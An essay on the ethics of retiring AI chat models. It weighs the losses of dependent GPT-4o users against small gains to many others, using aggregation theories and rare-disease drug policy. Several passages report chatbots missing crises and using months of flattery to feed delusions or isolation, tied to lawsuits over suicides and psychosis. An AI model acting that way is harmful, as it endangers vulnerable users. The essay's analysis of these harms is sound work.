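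Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. The announcement followed lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and severe distress. Until the cutoff, the company limited these users to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit in steps. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. According to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), the company had settled lawsuits against it by June 2026.

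The restriction removed the risk of open-ended chat for any minor the company correctly identified. Unlike routing, it did not depend on a system detecting a crisis in time, and it left the product unchanged for adults.

Teenagers who used the app safely or relied on it for company lost out. The falling time limit let the heaviest users cut down gradually, but it did not affect someone who chatted for 20 minutes a day until the limit fell below that or chat ended. The transition took 27 days, which was longer than the 15 days OpenAI gave GPT-4o's subscribers but short for a teenager who had few other people to talk to. A gradual reduction works best if the company uses the time to help people find support elsewhere.

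Age is also a rough measure of vulnerability. Three of the five people whose deaths feature in the early ChatGPT lawsuits were adults, so a similar age limit on ChatGPT would not have covered them. A service has to work out who is under 18, so some adults either have to prove their age or lose access by mistake.

An age limit could still have been useful for GPT-4o. In Keeman and Keeman's study, the model scored lowest in the conversation with a 17-year-old, and barring minors would have addressed that danger while leaving the model available to adults. However, an age limit would not have protected a man in his forties with bipolar disorder.

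### Whether the two groups are the same people

If a model helps some people and harms others, a company can try to separate the two groups, for example by age or by restricting certain uses. If it helps and harms the same people, the company has to weigh the benefit against the harm for each person, and it should ask them about both.

A user's consent has some value, but mania and delusions impair the judgement a person needs to recognise them. Users could agree in advance, while they are well, that the service may switch models if certain signs appear, and perhaps name someone for it to contact. Consent cannot settle cases in which somebody else is at risk, because that person has not agreed to the risk.

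The company also has to count only the harm that retiring the old model would prevent. In the example service, 500,000 people use the old model. If they are the same people all week and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning, that is 750 people. If the old model answers 30% of these people badly and the new one 18%, a reduction of 40%, retirement would reduce the number who get a bad answer from 225 to 135 a week, a benefit of 90 fewer people.

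A company cannot directly compare those 90 with the 5,000 people who would lose something irreplaceable, because a bad answer may do no harm or may lead to a death. The benefit also recurs every week, while the loss happens once, and some of the 90 may be among the 5,000. But a company that has estimated both numbers can see what it needs to find out next.

### Whether the harm can be undone

Death is irreversible, and psychosis can have lasting effects. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents two people who allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, describes them as recovering but with scars that may never heal. A company can restore a model as long as it keeps the weights, but restoring it doesn't undo a missed deadline or months of grief.

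This difference favours restricting a model quickly when there is credible evidence, even if incomplete, that it is contributing to deaths. The company should make the restriction temporary, say what it is investigating, set a date for a decision and keep the model ready to run.

Removing a model can also cause irreversible harm, because a person who loses their main source of support may be at higher risk of suicide. The company should prepare by offering crisis contacts, a way to reach a human and a replacement model with access to the user's history. It should watch for harm as closely after the restriction as it did before.

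### Whether a safeguard can replace removal

Safeguards work best against dangers that a separate system can detect in a few messages. GPT-4o's failure to recognise a crisis in a teenager with a history of self-harm is one example, because a company can add a better detector without changing how the model talks to everyone else. The company can test this safeguard on scripted conversations and should publish how many crises it misses and how often it raises false alarms.

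Flattery that builds up over months is harder to stop with safeguards outside the model. A model can slowly encourage someone to believe they have a special mission, or to give up their friends, without any single reply looking dangerous. A detector could review the whole chat history, but that is more intrusive and may still miss the pattern. If the problem is the model's usual way of talking, the company may have to retrain or remove the model, and either would be a loss for people who loved how it talked.

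The company should compare the effects of keeping the model with the safeguard in place and of removing it. If it removes the model, users will move to its newer model, a competitor's app or a model on their own computer, and some of these may be less safe. OpenAI had been routing sensitive GPT-4o conversations for more than four months when it announced the model's retirement, long enough to learn whether routing protected people. Publishing the results would have helped outsiders judge whether safety required removing the model.

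OpenAI decided to keep fixed versions of GPT-4o on the API until January 2027. Developers can add their own safeguards, so this does not prove that the model was safe enough for a chat app. But it would be hard to reconcile with a claim that no safeguard could make GPT-4o acceptable, which OpenAI has not made. A company facing lawsuits over a model has a reason to avoid calling it unsafe. If safety did influence the decision to remove GPT-4o from the chat app, OpenAI's silence about it left users arguing against a usage figure when they could have been discussing which protections would let them keep the model.

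## Weighing a few large losses against many small gains

Even if a company knows who would gain and who would lose from retiring a model, and by how much, it still has to decide whether the gains justify the losses. In the example service, 499.5 million people would each gain 0.01 units, or a couple of minutes, while 5,000 of the old model's 500,000 users would each lose 500 units, or roughly 500 afternoons. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices, but different rules would lead the company to different decisions.

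### Adding up gains and losses

Utilitarians add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the highest total. If Δᵢ is the change in person *i*'s welfare from retiring the model, the company should retire it when Σ Δᵢ is above zero. The gains come to 4.995 million units and the losses to 3.85 million, so on this view the company should retire the model.

Adding up gains and losses across users counts everyone equally and takes small improvements seriously, as a company with hundreds of millions of users should. But it also permits grave harm to one person if enough other people each gain something trivial. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room. His hand is crushed and he is getting painful electric shocks. The station can free him now by interrupting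 a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks Jones should be freed at once, however many people are watching. Adding up the viewers' annoyance would justify making him wait if the audience were large enough.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejected adding up different people's losses and gains. He imagines having enough of a drug to save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. If he had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance, and he would do the same for one person against fifty. He argues that when five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as death. Likewise, nobody in the example service receives 4.995 million units, and the most anyone gains is a couple of minutes.

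Taurek's argument assumes that a third party may do whatever an affected person may do. If I may save my own arm instead of a stranger's life, a bystander may also save my arm and let the stranger die. Parfit (1978) replied in *Innumerate Ethics* that the cases differ because I have a reason to favour my own arm that the bystander lacks. A company is in the bystander's position. Each user may care more about their own two minutes than about a stranger's loss, but that does not give the company permission to put those minutes first.

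Norcross (1997) gives the best defence of adding up losses across people. *Comparing Harms* argues that enough headaches can outweigh a death, moving by small steps from a terrible harm to a trivial one. The same argument applies to the example of lost afternoons. Suppose ten people losing 100 afternoons each is worse than one person losing 500, and that the outcome gets worse every time we divide the loss per person by five and multiply the number of people by ten. After seven steps, ten million people lose 0.0064 afternoons each, or about a minute and a half. If every step is right, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, their combined loss is worse than one person's loss of 500 afternoons. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step fails or deny that "worse than" carries over.

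Norcross also points out that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives, and the main benefit of higher limits is convenience, but few people think the government is obliged to impose the lower limit. Norcross tries eight ways of distinguishing this from killing an innocent person to cure headaches, including the difference between killing and letting die, and finds that none works. Consent, for example, doesn't separate the two cases, because some victims of higher speed limits are children who never chose the risk, and others die from the extra pollution without going near a car.

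### Extra weight for people who are worse off

Prioritarians also add up people's welfare, but they give a unit more weight when it goes to someone who has less. They maximise Σ *f*(*wᵢ*), where *wᵢ* is a person's level of welfare and *f* rises more slowly as welfare increases. If *f* is the natural logarithm, a common choice, a unit counts twice as much when it goes to a person at 500 as when it goes to a person at 1,000.

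To apply this to the example service, we have to assume starting levels. If everyone starts at 1,000, a fall to 500 counts as about 693 ordinary units instead of 500. The weighted losses then come to about 4.8 million units, just under the gains, so the company should still retire the model.

But the people who lose most may already have been worse off, like some of Duchesne and Xu's disabled respondents and the more isolated Soulmate users. If the 5,000 start at 600 and fall to 100, each of their losses counts as about 1,792 units. The weighted total rises to about 10.3 million, more than twice the gains, so under this rule the company should keep the model. A company using the rule therefore needs to know how people were doing before the change as well as how much they would lose.

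Critics object that giving extra weight to the worse off only raises the number of small gains needed to outweigh a grave harm. Suppose the service grows until just over a billion people each gain their two minutes, while the number of old-model users stays the same. Even with the 5,000 starting at 600, this view then implies that the company should retire the model, although nothing has changed for them. A prioritarian can consistently reply that a benefit to twice as many people is a stronger reason, but this means the same harm to the same people becomes easier to justify as a company grows.

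### Protecting the worst-off person first

The maximin rule avoids this by ignoring totals. Under this rule, the company should choose the option with the highest level for the worst-off person, which is the lowest *wᵢ* under that option. If everyone starts at 1,000, the lowest level is 500 if the model is retired and 1,000 if the model stays, so the company should keep it.

Under maximin, the company should also keep the model if only one person would lose 500 units and nobody else would lose anything. That person could block an improvement for half a billion people, and could block the next one too. Maximin is therefore unworkable as a general rule for retirements, because with enough users, someone will always lose a lot from a change.

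A less obvious problem is that the worst-off person may not be the one who loses most. Among 500 million users, the worst-off might be someone in a suicidal crisis whom the old model answers badly. Maximin would then favour retiring the model, however much that harmed the 5,000. A defender of maximin could limit the rule to severe losses that the company has no other way to prevent. One user's loss would then rarely hold up a launch, because a company can usually afford to help one person individually. With that limit, maximin gives companies a good reason to examine the worst case closely before deciding.

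### Leaving out gains that are too small to compare

Many philosophers think the number of people affected should count when the losses on each side are similarly serious, but not when the people on one side would each lose only something trivial. This position is called limited aggregation. Scanlon proposed that a smaller harm should count against a larger one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one.

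Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, turned this into a procedure. Everyone with something at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they would benefit and the worse off they would otherwise be. The decision-maker discards any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing against it, then chooses the option for which the remaining claims have the greatest total strength.

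Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking whether a person could permissibly put their own claim first. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their only medicine on themselves instead of saving a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death, and preventing enough cases of it can outweigh saving one life. Someone with a headache may not use the medicine on themselves and let the stranger die, so preventing headaches cannot outweigh saving a life, however many are prevented.

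In the example service, nobody could decently insist on gaining a couple of minutes if a stranger would lose 500 afternoons as a result. All 499.5 million claims to the small gain therefore don't count, and the company should keep the model. Other large claims could still outweigh those of the 5,000. If the freed hardware would also spare 10,000 other people a loss of 400 units each, their claims would count, and the total of 4 million units would outweigh everything the old model's users stand to lose.

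Limited aggregation fits many people's judgements. Voorhoeve reports an online survey in which 532 people considered both of his comparisons. About 64% thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh saving a life but that curing headaches never could. Another 31% thought neither could, as maximin implies, and only 4% thought both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Public reaction to a real policy also fits limited aggregation. In 1990, officials in Oregon drew up priorities for Medicaid, the public health programme for poorer Americans, and the public was outraged that their cost-effectiveness ranking put capping teeth above treating appendicitis that would otherwise be fatal.

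A practical objection is that health systems routinely treat minor ailments while some patients with serious ones go untreated. Voorhoeve replies that covering colds and headaches may make people willing to pay more into the system, in which case the money does not come from dying patients. Likewise, if an AI company's small improvements attract subscribers whose fees help pay for keeping the old model, the two groups of users are not competing.

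A related worry is that limited aggregation would forbid nearly every retirement, because someone always loses twenty afternoons so that others can gain two minutes. Judging the retirement policy as a whole, instead of each decision separately, helps address this. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, notes that a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant to a death even if each ailment is not. If the service retires ten models a year for ten years, and each retirement brings everyone 0.01 units, each person gains one unit, or a whole afternoon. That gain is comparable with what most old-model users lose in a single retirement, so the company can go on retiring models in general, but it still isn't comparable with a loss of 500 afternoons.

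### Where limited aggregation gives inconsistent answers

Limited aggregation can make a choice between two options depend on a third that nobody will choose. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a twentieth as strong as its strongest competitor, and the company can afford one of these projects:

| Project | People helped | Loss each avoids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 5,000 | 500 units | 2.5 million |
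| Repair a broken feature | 60,000 | 50 units | 3 million |
| Simplify the menu | 4 million | 3 units | 12 million |

If the company can only make the repair or simplify the menu, it should simplify the menu. If it can also keep the old model, the menu claims are too weak to count against a loss of 500, and the repair beats keeping the old model by 3 million to 2.5 million. The company therefore switches from simplifying the menu to making the repair because it could keep the old model, even though it won't.

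Voorhoeve thinks this is less strange than it looks, because promises work the same way. Suppose you have a spare room and would rather live alone than take in an asylum seeker. Taking them in would be generous, but it is not your duty. Then an old friend asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You may no longer keep the room empty for your own comfort, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead of your friend. His request rules out one option even if you don't choose to house him. But when compared two at a time, the company's projects form a cycle, in which the menu beats the repair, the repair beats the old model and the old model beats the menu. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems this creates.

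Tomlin found that limited aggregation can lead to a result that is harder to accept. A lifeboat crew can save 100 people from a mild impairment or ten others from a severe one, and their ethics adviser sends them to the 100. On the way, they learn that someone with the 100 is dying. If the adviser measures every claim against the strongest one present, the mild impairments no longer count. Only the dying person's claim is left on that side, and ten severe impairments outweigh one death, so the adviser tells the crew to turn round, even though the group they were going to save now includes someone in greater need. Measuring each claim only against those it competes with avoids this result but leads to others just as odd, such as counting one person's mild impairment while ignoring a billion identical ones on the other side. Tomlin had been ready to accept limited aggregation until he worked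 out these cases. Mann still defends it in *The relevance view*.

Grouping decisions differently can also reverse the verdict, a problem Joe Horton raised. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, gives an example in which four lost limbs match one death, four lost fingers match one case of paraplegia, and lost fingers are not relevant to death. A hospital should prevent five lost limbs instead of one death, and a thousand lost fingers instead of a hundred cases of paraplegia. But if the same patients are paired differently, it should prevent the death instead of the thousand lost fingers, and the hundred cases of paraplegia instead of the five lost limbs. The hospital would then help only the patients it passed over under the first pairing.

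Hart accepts that no version of limited aggregation can escape this, but compares it to picking a football team. The best player in each position may not make the best team, because players affect one another, and claims may also affect one another. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) uses cases involving risk to argue that no partly aggregative view can be adequate. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Patrick Wu (2021) replies that the conflict is really with certain principles about choices over time, and that we have independent reasons to reject those principles.

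Companies face the grouping problem in practice. In January 2026, OpenAI announced the retirement of four models from ChatGPT together, but it could have judged each separately. A company that uses limited aggregation should decide how to group its decisions, and which losses count as comparable, before it sees which grouping favours the result it wants. None of these puzzles arises in the example service, because every gain from retirement is tiny and every serious loss counts against retirement.

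Tomlin also points out that real decisions about resources rarely require helping all of one group or all of another. If the service could preserve access for just the 5,000, it would avoid 2.5 million units of loss. Even someone who simply adds up gains and losses should prefer this to full retirement, unless it reduced everyone else's gain of 4.995 million units by more than about half.

### How much depends on one invented number

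The 500-unit loss in the example is invented, and no survey could measure such a loss precisely. Only that number changes in the table. Everyone is assumed to start at 1,000 units, and the prioritarian column uses the logarithm.

| Loss to each of the 5,000 | Adding up | Extra weight for the worse off | Worst-off first | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Retire | Retire | Keep | Keep |
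| 500 | Retire | Retire | Keep | Keep |
| 600 | Retire | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 750 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The result changes at 729 units if the company adds up gains and losses, and at about 517 under the prioritarian rule. A company can't expect anyone to say whether losing a working method is as bad as losing 500 afternoons or 750. The number of people affected is just as uncertain. Uneven survey response rates could nearly double the estimate, which would put the losses above the gains, or halve it, which would make retirement look easy to justify.

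The two right-hand columns are steadier because they ignore the total, but they depend on other judgements. Maximin requires the company to identify the worst-off person correctly. Limited aggregation requires it to decide that two minutes cannot count against a grave loss. That judgement is easier to defend than any estimate of the total, which is a good reason to prefer limited aggregation when individual losses are this much larger than individual gains. When the difference is smaller, the company should add up the gains and losses, giving extra weight to people who were already badly off, and check whether reasonable changes to the numbers would change the verdict.

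### Before and after people know who will lose

A company might argue that its users would have agreed to the retirement in advance. Taurek considers a similar argument about an island where everyone shares the cost of an evacuation ship. If nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, they can all agree to send the ship to the larger group, because that gives each person the best chance of rescue. But if most people live in the north and a few in the south, the southerners know the ship will probably leave them behind. Taurek expects them to hold out for a fairer policy, a lower contribution or some compensation.

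In the example service, the argument works only for someone who has no idea which group they belong to.

| What a person knows | Chance of losing 500 units | Expected effect of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they use the service | 1 in 100,000 | A gain of about 0.002 units |
| That they use the old model | 1 in 100 | A loss of 7.7 units |
| That they are among its most dependent tenth | 8 in 100 | A loss of at least 40 units |

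The last row assumes that the company can identify the 50,000 most dependent users and that 4,000 of the 5,000 harmed users are among them. These 50,000 are in the same position as the people in the south of the island. The company cannot tell them that they faced the same risk as everyone else, because their risk was already 8,000 times the average user's when it made the decision.

Norcross gives a good reason to think a company can't avoid the problem by not looking at its usage data. He imagines a governor who, after a disaster in New York, has the few survivors listed and killed, and another who bombs the city without finding out who they are. The second governor acts no better than the first. Likewise, if a company could easily learn that some users faced much worse odds, remaining ignorant doesn't improve its moral position.

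Small risks also add up over time. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. Most people would rather run such a risk than have a headache all day. Together, these judgements imply that one death is better than five million headaches. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, similarly argues that taking a tiny risk often enough will probably kill someone. If each user faced a 1 in 100,000 chance of severe loss at each of the service's hundred retirements in ten years, the risk would add up to about 1 in 1,000 per user, or 500,000 severe losses in total. A company that calls each retirement an acceptable gamble should be willing to defend that total.

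The fairest time to seek agreement is when a model launches, before people rely on it. If the company says at launch how long the model will be available, users can decide how much to build around it. This won't make everyone's odds equal, because some disabled people will know from the start that they are more likely to need a particular model. But it gives most users a real choice, which they lose once the company announces a retirement date.

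### What a company owes its users

A company can have an obligation to particular users even if breaking it would do more good overall. Taurek supposes that the five people who need his drug had a contract with him to deliver it. His wish to give it to a friend instead wouldn't change what he ought to do. Likewise, a company can't cancel a promise because doing so would save 499.5 million people two minutes each.

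What a company owes its users depends on what it promised them. Sam Altman promised GPT-4o's users "plenty of notice", but he did not promise to keep the model. That promise gave subscribers a claim to more than 15 days' notice, but not to permanent access. A much more important concern can also override a promise, as in Voorhoeve's example of the spare room. Evidence that a model was contributing to deaths would justify breaking a promise of three months' notice, but a wish to free some hardware early would not.

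People can also have a claim on a company that led them to depend on it, even if it promised them nothing. Scanlon argues that if you deliberately or carelessly lead someone to expect something, and have good reason to think they will suffer a significant loss by relying on it, you must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. A timely warning or compensation may be enough. OpenAI encouraged people to build habits and histories around GPT-4o by making it the default for so long and giving it a memory of past chats. Those who did so before August 2025 have a strong claim because they had no warning. Someone who first built a business process around GPT-4o that autumn has a weaker claim, because they knew OpenAI had already removed it once.

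Payment supports a narrower claim. A monthly subscription buys a month of service, and a customer who paid for a year mainly to use one model has a good case for a refund if the company withdraws it before the year ends. Subscribers could also argue, like Taurek's islanders, that they have all helped to pay for a shared resource and have an equal claim to benefit from it. That would entitle the minority to a fair share of the company's effort, though not necessarily to the model they want. Payment is a poor guide to how much someone loses, since a free user may depend on a model as heavily as a subscriber and be unable to afford an alternative.

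### Whether a strong preference is a need

Some people who say they cannot do without a model would be seriously worse off without it, while others just want it very much. In an earlier essay, *Preference and Urgency* (1975), Scanlon gives the example of a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god. He may want the monument more than food, but he has a stronger claim to other people's help with food. On this view, the strength of a claim depends on how important the thing is to a person's life by standards that others can share, and not only on how badly that person wants it.

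Charging $10,000 a month for GPT-4o, as one user suggested, would test people's preferences and wealth. A rich enthusiast might pay, while someone who used the model to manage a disability could not. A more useful test is to ask what would go wrong in a person's life without the model and whether anything else could prevent it. People need the model or an adequate substitute if they could no longer keep a job, communicate with their family or finish a long-running experiment without it, but they only have a preference if they could do everything they did before and would just enjoy it less.

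Attachment to a model is hard to classify as either a need or a preference. Some people will argue that grief is a real harm whether or not outsiders think the loss important, and the studies of Replika and Soulmate support them. A person who stops sleeping or eating after losing a companion has a need, even though it began as a preference. They may need time, support or a gradual ending rather than indefinite access to the same model.

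Companies should also be careful about who decides whether something is a need or a preference. People who have never relied on a chatbot may dismiss an unfamiliar need as a mere preference, especially if the person describing it sounds emotional. Preferences still count when the company adds up gains and losses, and they are worth satisfying when the company can do so easily.

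## What rare-disease drug policy shows

Governments have faced a similar choice for decades when deciding how to pay for rare-disease medicines. Such a medicine may transform the lives of a few hundred people, but the same money could help far more people with common illnesses. In 1983 the United States passed the first law to encourage these medicines, and the European Union and England later adopted their own rules. Their experience shows how a small group can get special treatment and how companies take advantage of that treatment.

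### Why small groups lose out

Developing a drug for a few hundred people can cost nearly as much as developing one for millions. If a drug costs £500 million to develop, a company can recover the money by charging £100 per patient if there are five million patients, but it would have to charge £1 million per patient if there are only 500. A company that doubts anyone will pay that much will work on a more common disease instead.

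A public health service that tries to get the most health from its budget also tends not to fund drugs for these patients. It compares each drug's cost with the health it adds, and at £1 million a patient, even a drug that works well usually looks like poor value.

An old AI model presents a similar problem, because the cost of running it is also largely fixed.

### Incentives for developers

The US Orphan Drug Act covers orphan drugs, which treat diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the country. An orphan drug's developer can claim a tax credit for 25% of the cost of clinical trials, down from 50% before 2017, according to TechTarget. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, also waives an application fee of almost $3 million.

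Exclusivity is probably the incentive companies want most. For seven years after approving an orphan drug, the FDA can't approve another company's drug with the same active ingredient for the same disease, according to *Better Late Than Never?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. In February 2026, Congress narrowed this protection from the whole disease to the use the FDA has approved. The FDA had long applied the rule this way but had lost in court, according to Axinn's *Oliver Twisted Again* (2026).

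The EU sets its limit at 5 people in 10,000 and, unlike the US, also requires the disease to be serious. A drug for a more common disease can currently qualify too if it would probably not earn back its costs without help. CMS's *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug regulation* describes a revision that would remove this option and end orphan status after seven years unless the company could show that its research was continuing and promising. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament agreed on the reform on 11 December 2025, and Barnes & Thornburg expected it to apply in full from late 2028 (*The EU Pharma Package*, 2026).

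Under an incentive China introduced in May 2026, some orphan drugs can get up to seven years of exclusivity, but only if the company can guarantee supply in China, according to Sidley's *The Evolving Global Landscape for Orphan Drug Exclusivity* (2026). This condition is useful because it should prevent a company from keeping competitors out of a market it has stopped serving.

### England's higher limit

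England also lets its health service pay more for some of these drugs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments to the National Health Service (NHS), compares them by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit that combines length and quality of life. One year in full health is one QALY, and so are two years at a quality of 0.5, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

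NICE normally accepts a cost of up to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, a range that the government raised in 2026. For very rare diseases, the limit is £100,000 to £300,000. NICE's *Highly specialised technologies* sets four conditions for this special route:

- The disease affects no more than 1 in 50,000 people in England, is lifelong and places an exceptional burden on patients and their families.
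- The treatment is an innovation for that disease, not an existing drug put to a new use.
- No more than 300 people in England are eligible for it.
- Existing care is inadequate, and the treatment is likely to help substantially.

The limit depends on how much each patient gains. According to BioCentury's *NICE updates appraisal policies* (2017), it is £100,000 per QALY for a drug that adds 10 QALYs or fewer, and rises by £10,000 for each further QALY, to a maximum of £300,000.

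Suppose a child with a very rare disease would live ten more years at a quality of 0.4, or 4 QALYs. A new drug would give the child 25 years at 0.8, or 20 QALYs, a gain of 16. Over the child's life, it would cost £2.4 million more than current care, or £150,000 for each QALY gained. For simplicity, this example ignores the lower weight that NICE gives to costs and benefits far in the future.

| | Ordinary route | Special route |
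|---|---|---|
| Highest limit per QALY | £35,000 | £160,000 |
| Highest acceptable extra cost for 16 QALYs | £560,000 | £2.56 million |
| Result at £2.4 million | Fails | Passes |

The special route leaves less money for treating other patients. If the NHS spent £2.4 million on treatments at its ordinary limit, it would gain between 69 and 96 QALYs instead of 16.

The sliding scale also favours large gains to each person. A drug that cost half as much and added 8 QALYs would be equally good value, at £150,000 per QALY, but it would fail because its limit would be £100,000 per QALY. The scale resembles limited aggregation in that many small gains cannot simply replace one large one.

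Even under the special route, NICE refused to recommend cerliponase alfa, which slows a form of Batten disease, a severe childhood illness. Its list price was more than £500,000 a year, and 30 to 50 children in the UK had the condition. In *Final decision on cerliponase alfa for Batten disease treatment confirmed*, NICE accepts that the drug works but calls its price "simply too high". Hello Rayo's *Only drug to treat debilitating childhood disease will no longer be funded* reports that NICE had already collected four years of patient data and that NHS funding would end for new cases.

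Such refusals are rare. By February 2026, NICE had recommended 32 of the 34 treatments (94%) it had evaluated through the special route, compared with 91% of all the medicines it evaluates. Companies know the higher limit and can set their prices to fit, so the similar rates don't show that the limit is unnecessary.

### Results and abuses

According to PolicyRisk, the United States had approved fewer than 40 orphan drugs before 1983 and more than 800 by 2026. The law doesn't explain all of this growth, since medical science also advanced. BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress* reports that fewer than 5% of rare diseases have an approved treatment.

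Many rare-disease drugs are very expensive, and PolicyRisk puts the price of some at $100,000 to more than $500,000 per patient a year. In Europe, *Do payers value rarity?* found that prices rise as diseases become rarer, especially among the rarest, although rarity has little effect on the cost of development. This is consistent with companies spreading a fixed cost over fewer patients, but a company with no competitors can also charge more than it needs to recover its costs. The consumer group Families USA (2025) objects that drug companies, after decades of generous incentives, use rare diseases to argue against lowering prices.

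A company can also make a common disease look like several rare ones. If a cancer affects a million Americans and researchers divide it into ten genetic types of 100,000 patients each, every type falls below the limit of 200,000. McCabe, Claxton and Tsuchiya (2005), in *Orphan drugs and the NHS*, warned that genetics would make such divisions more common. The University of Oslo describes drug companies using them to charge far more for cancer drugs than for ordinary medicines. Sometimes the division is justified because a drug works only on tumours with a particular mutation, but it becomes an abuse when a company receives orphan-drug support it didn't need. A drug approved for several rare diseases can keep its orphan status even if its combined market is large.

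Pricing rules can encourage companies to seek orphan status more often. An orphan designation marks a drug as a candidate for rare-disease incentives. Orphan drugs used to lose their exemption from US government price negotiations if they received a second designation, but Congress widened the exemption in July 2025. *Early Patterns in Second Orphan Drug Designations* found 27 drugs that received a second designation over the next six months, 15 of them for rare cancers. This is weak evidence of abuse, because at least 12 of the designations were for conditions affecting fewer than 50,000 Americans, and some of the companies may have planned their research long before the law changed.

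NICE tries to prevent slicing by defining a disease before it counts the patients. It doesn't accept a subgroup based on age, sex, severity or genetic type unless the division makes clinical sense. It also excludes a treatment that is likely to suit other patients with the same disease later.

Strict cut-offs create a different unfairness. NICE's is 1 in 50,000, or about 1,100 people in England, and drugs for a slightly more common disease must go through the ordinary route, however severe the disease is. Clarke, Ellis and Brownrigg (2021), in *The impact of rarity in NICE's health technology appraisals*, found that appraisals of orphan drugs on that route took 370 days on average, compared with 277 for other drugs, and that these orphan drugs got worse results than the ones on the special route. All three worked for the drug company Pfizer, which has an interest in wider access to the higher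 limit, but the gap in waiting times is large.

### Whether rarity itself should count

McCabe and colleagues argue that the NHS should not pay more for a drug just because few people need it. They imagine two groups of patients, one with a rare disease and one with a common disease, who are equally ill and would benefit equally from treatment. Treatment costs £1,000 per person for the rare disease and £100 for the common one. With £1,000, the NHS can treat one person with the rare disease or ten with the common one. Choosing the person with the rare disease means valuing their health ten times as highly as that of each person with the common disease, and they see no reason why having a common disease should make someone's health worth less.

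They also reject the usual practical arguments. Good evidence is hard to collect from a few hundred patients, but the ordinary rules already accept weaker evidence for small groups because a mistake has smaller consequences overall. High development costs explain why a company charges so much, but they don't make the health gained from its drug more valuable. McCabe (2006) answers the argument that paying for new treatments preserves hope of a cure by pointing out that many common diseases have no cure either.

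*Societal views on orphan drugs* (Desser, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey in which 1,547 Norwegians aged 40 to 67 were asked to choose between funding treatment for a rare disease and for a common one. Most showed no preference for treating the rare disease.

| Cost of treating each patient | Favoured the rare disease | Favoured the common disease | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
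| The same for both diseases | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| Four times as much for the rare disease | 7% | 45% | 47% |

The same people strongly agreed that patients with rare diseases should have a right to treatment even if it costs more (an average of 4.5 out of 5), but they were much less willing to apply this principle when other patients would lose out.

Other surveys found different preferences because their questions differed. *Societal Preferences for Funding Orphan Drugs in the United Kingdom* surveyed 3,950 adults, of whom 32% favoured treating rare diseases and 14% favoured treating common ones. Support for treating rare diseases fell to 23% when their treatments cost ten times as much. When the choice was between treating rare-disease patients and avoiding a longer waiting list, 34% chose treatment and 43% chose avoiding the longer list.

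*Societal preferences for granting orphan drugs special status in reimbursement decisions* reports a survey about orphan drugs that were too expensive to fund under the ordinary rules. Across ten such choices, 36% of respondents always wanted to pay for the drug and 17% never did. The rest gave mixed answers and were more likely to approve a drug if it brought considerable benefit. Richardson (2015), in *Evidence of a public preference for funding high cost ultra rare disorders*, also found public support for expensive treatments. A company that surveys its users about keeping an old model should therefore tell them what everyone else would give up to keep it.

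Severity is a better reason than rarity for helping patients with rare diseases. If a rare disease and a common one are both mild or both severe, few people would choose to treat the smaller group. If the common disease is severe and the rare one mild, the common disease clearly comes first. The smaller group has the stronger claim only when its disease is severe and the common one is mild, so the claim must come from how ill its members are.

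A lack of alternatives matters for a similar reason. A patient who already has a good treatment loses little if the health service refuses a new one, but a patient with no other treatment may lose years of life. NICE's special route has criteria for both severity and lack of alternatives, although it also requires the disease to be rare.

When companies decide which drugs to develop, they can pass over a severe illness simply because too few people have it, and incentives can correct this. But once a treatment exists, the number of patients doesn't show how much any one of them needs it.

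### The rule of rescue

People often feel they must save an identifiable person in serious danger, whatever it costs. They will pay for a helicopter to search for a missing climber without asking how many road deaths the same money could prevent. The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen named this the rule of rescue in 1986.

The rule helps explain public support for rare-disease drugs. The patients are few, and newspapers can print their names and photographs. Other patients lose out when the NHS spends money on these drugs, but they don't know it. NICE says it can't apply the rule, but its special route has a similar effect, because NICE accepts a large harm to unknown patients to help a small group with severe needs.

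The rule is an unreliable guide to who should get help, because a person's need doesn't grow when somebody learns their name. A doctor has special duties to the patient in the room, but a body that decides for the whole population owes the patients it never meets as much as the ones it does.

AI companies face the same temptation. OpenAI could see the people who held a vigil for GPT-4o outside its offices, but not those who had told nobody about their AI companion. The rule can also favour retiring a model, because a lawsuit identifies a person whom the model allegedly harmed. A company should use individual stories to learn what kinds of harm occur, and then look for other people in the same position.

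### What carries over to model retirement

AI companies could use a size threshold as drug policy does, to decide when a small group needs a closer look. Orphan drug rules make a disease eligible for help because few people have it, whereas OpenAI cited GPT-4o's low usage as a reason to retire the model.

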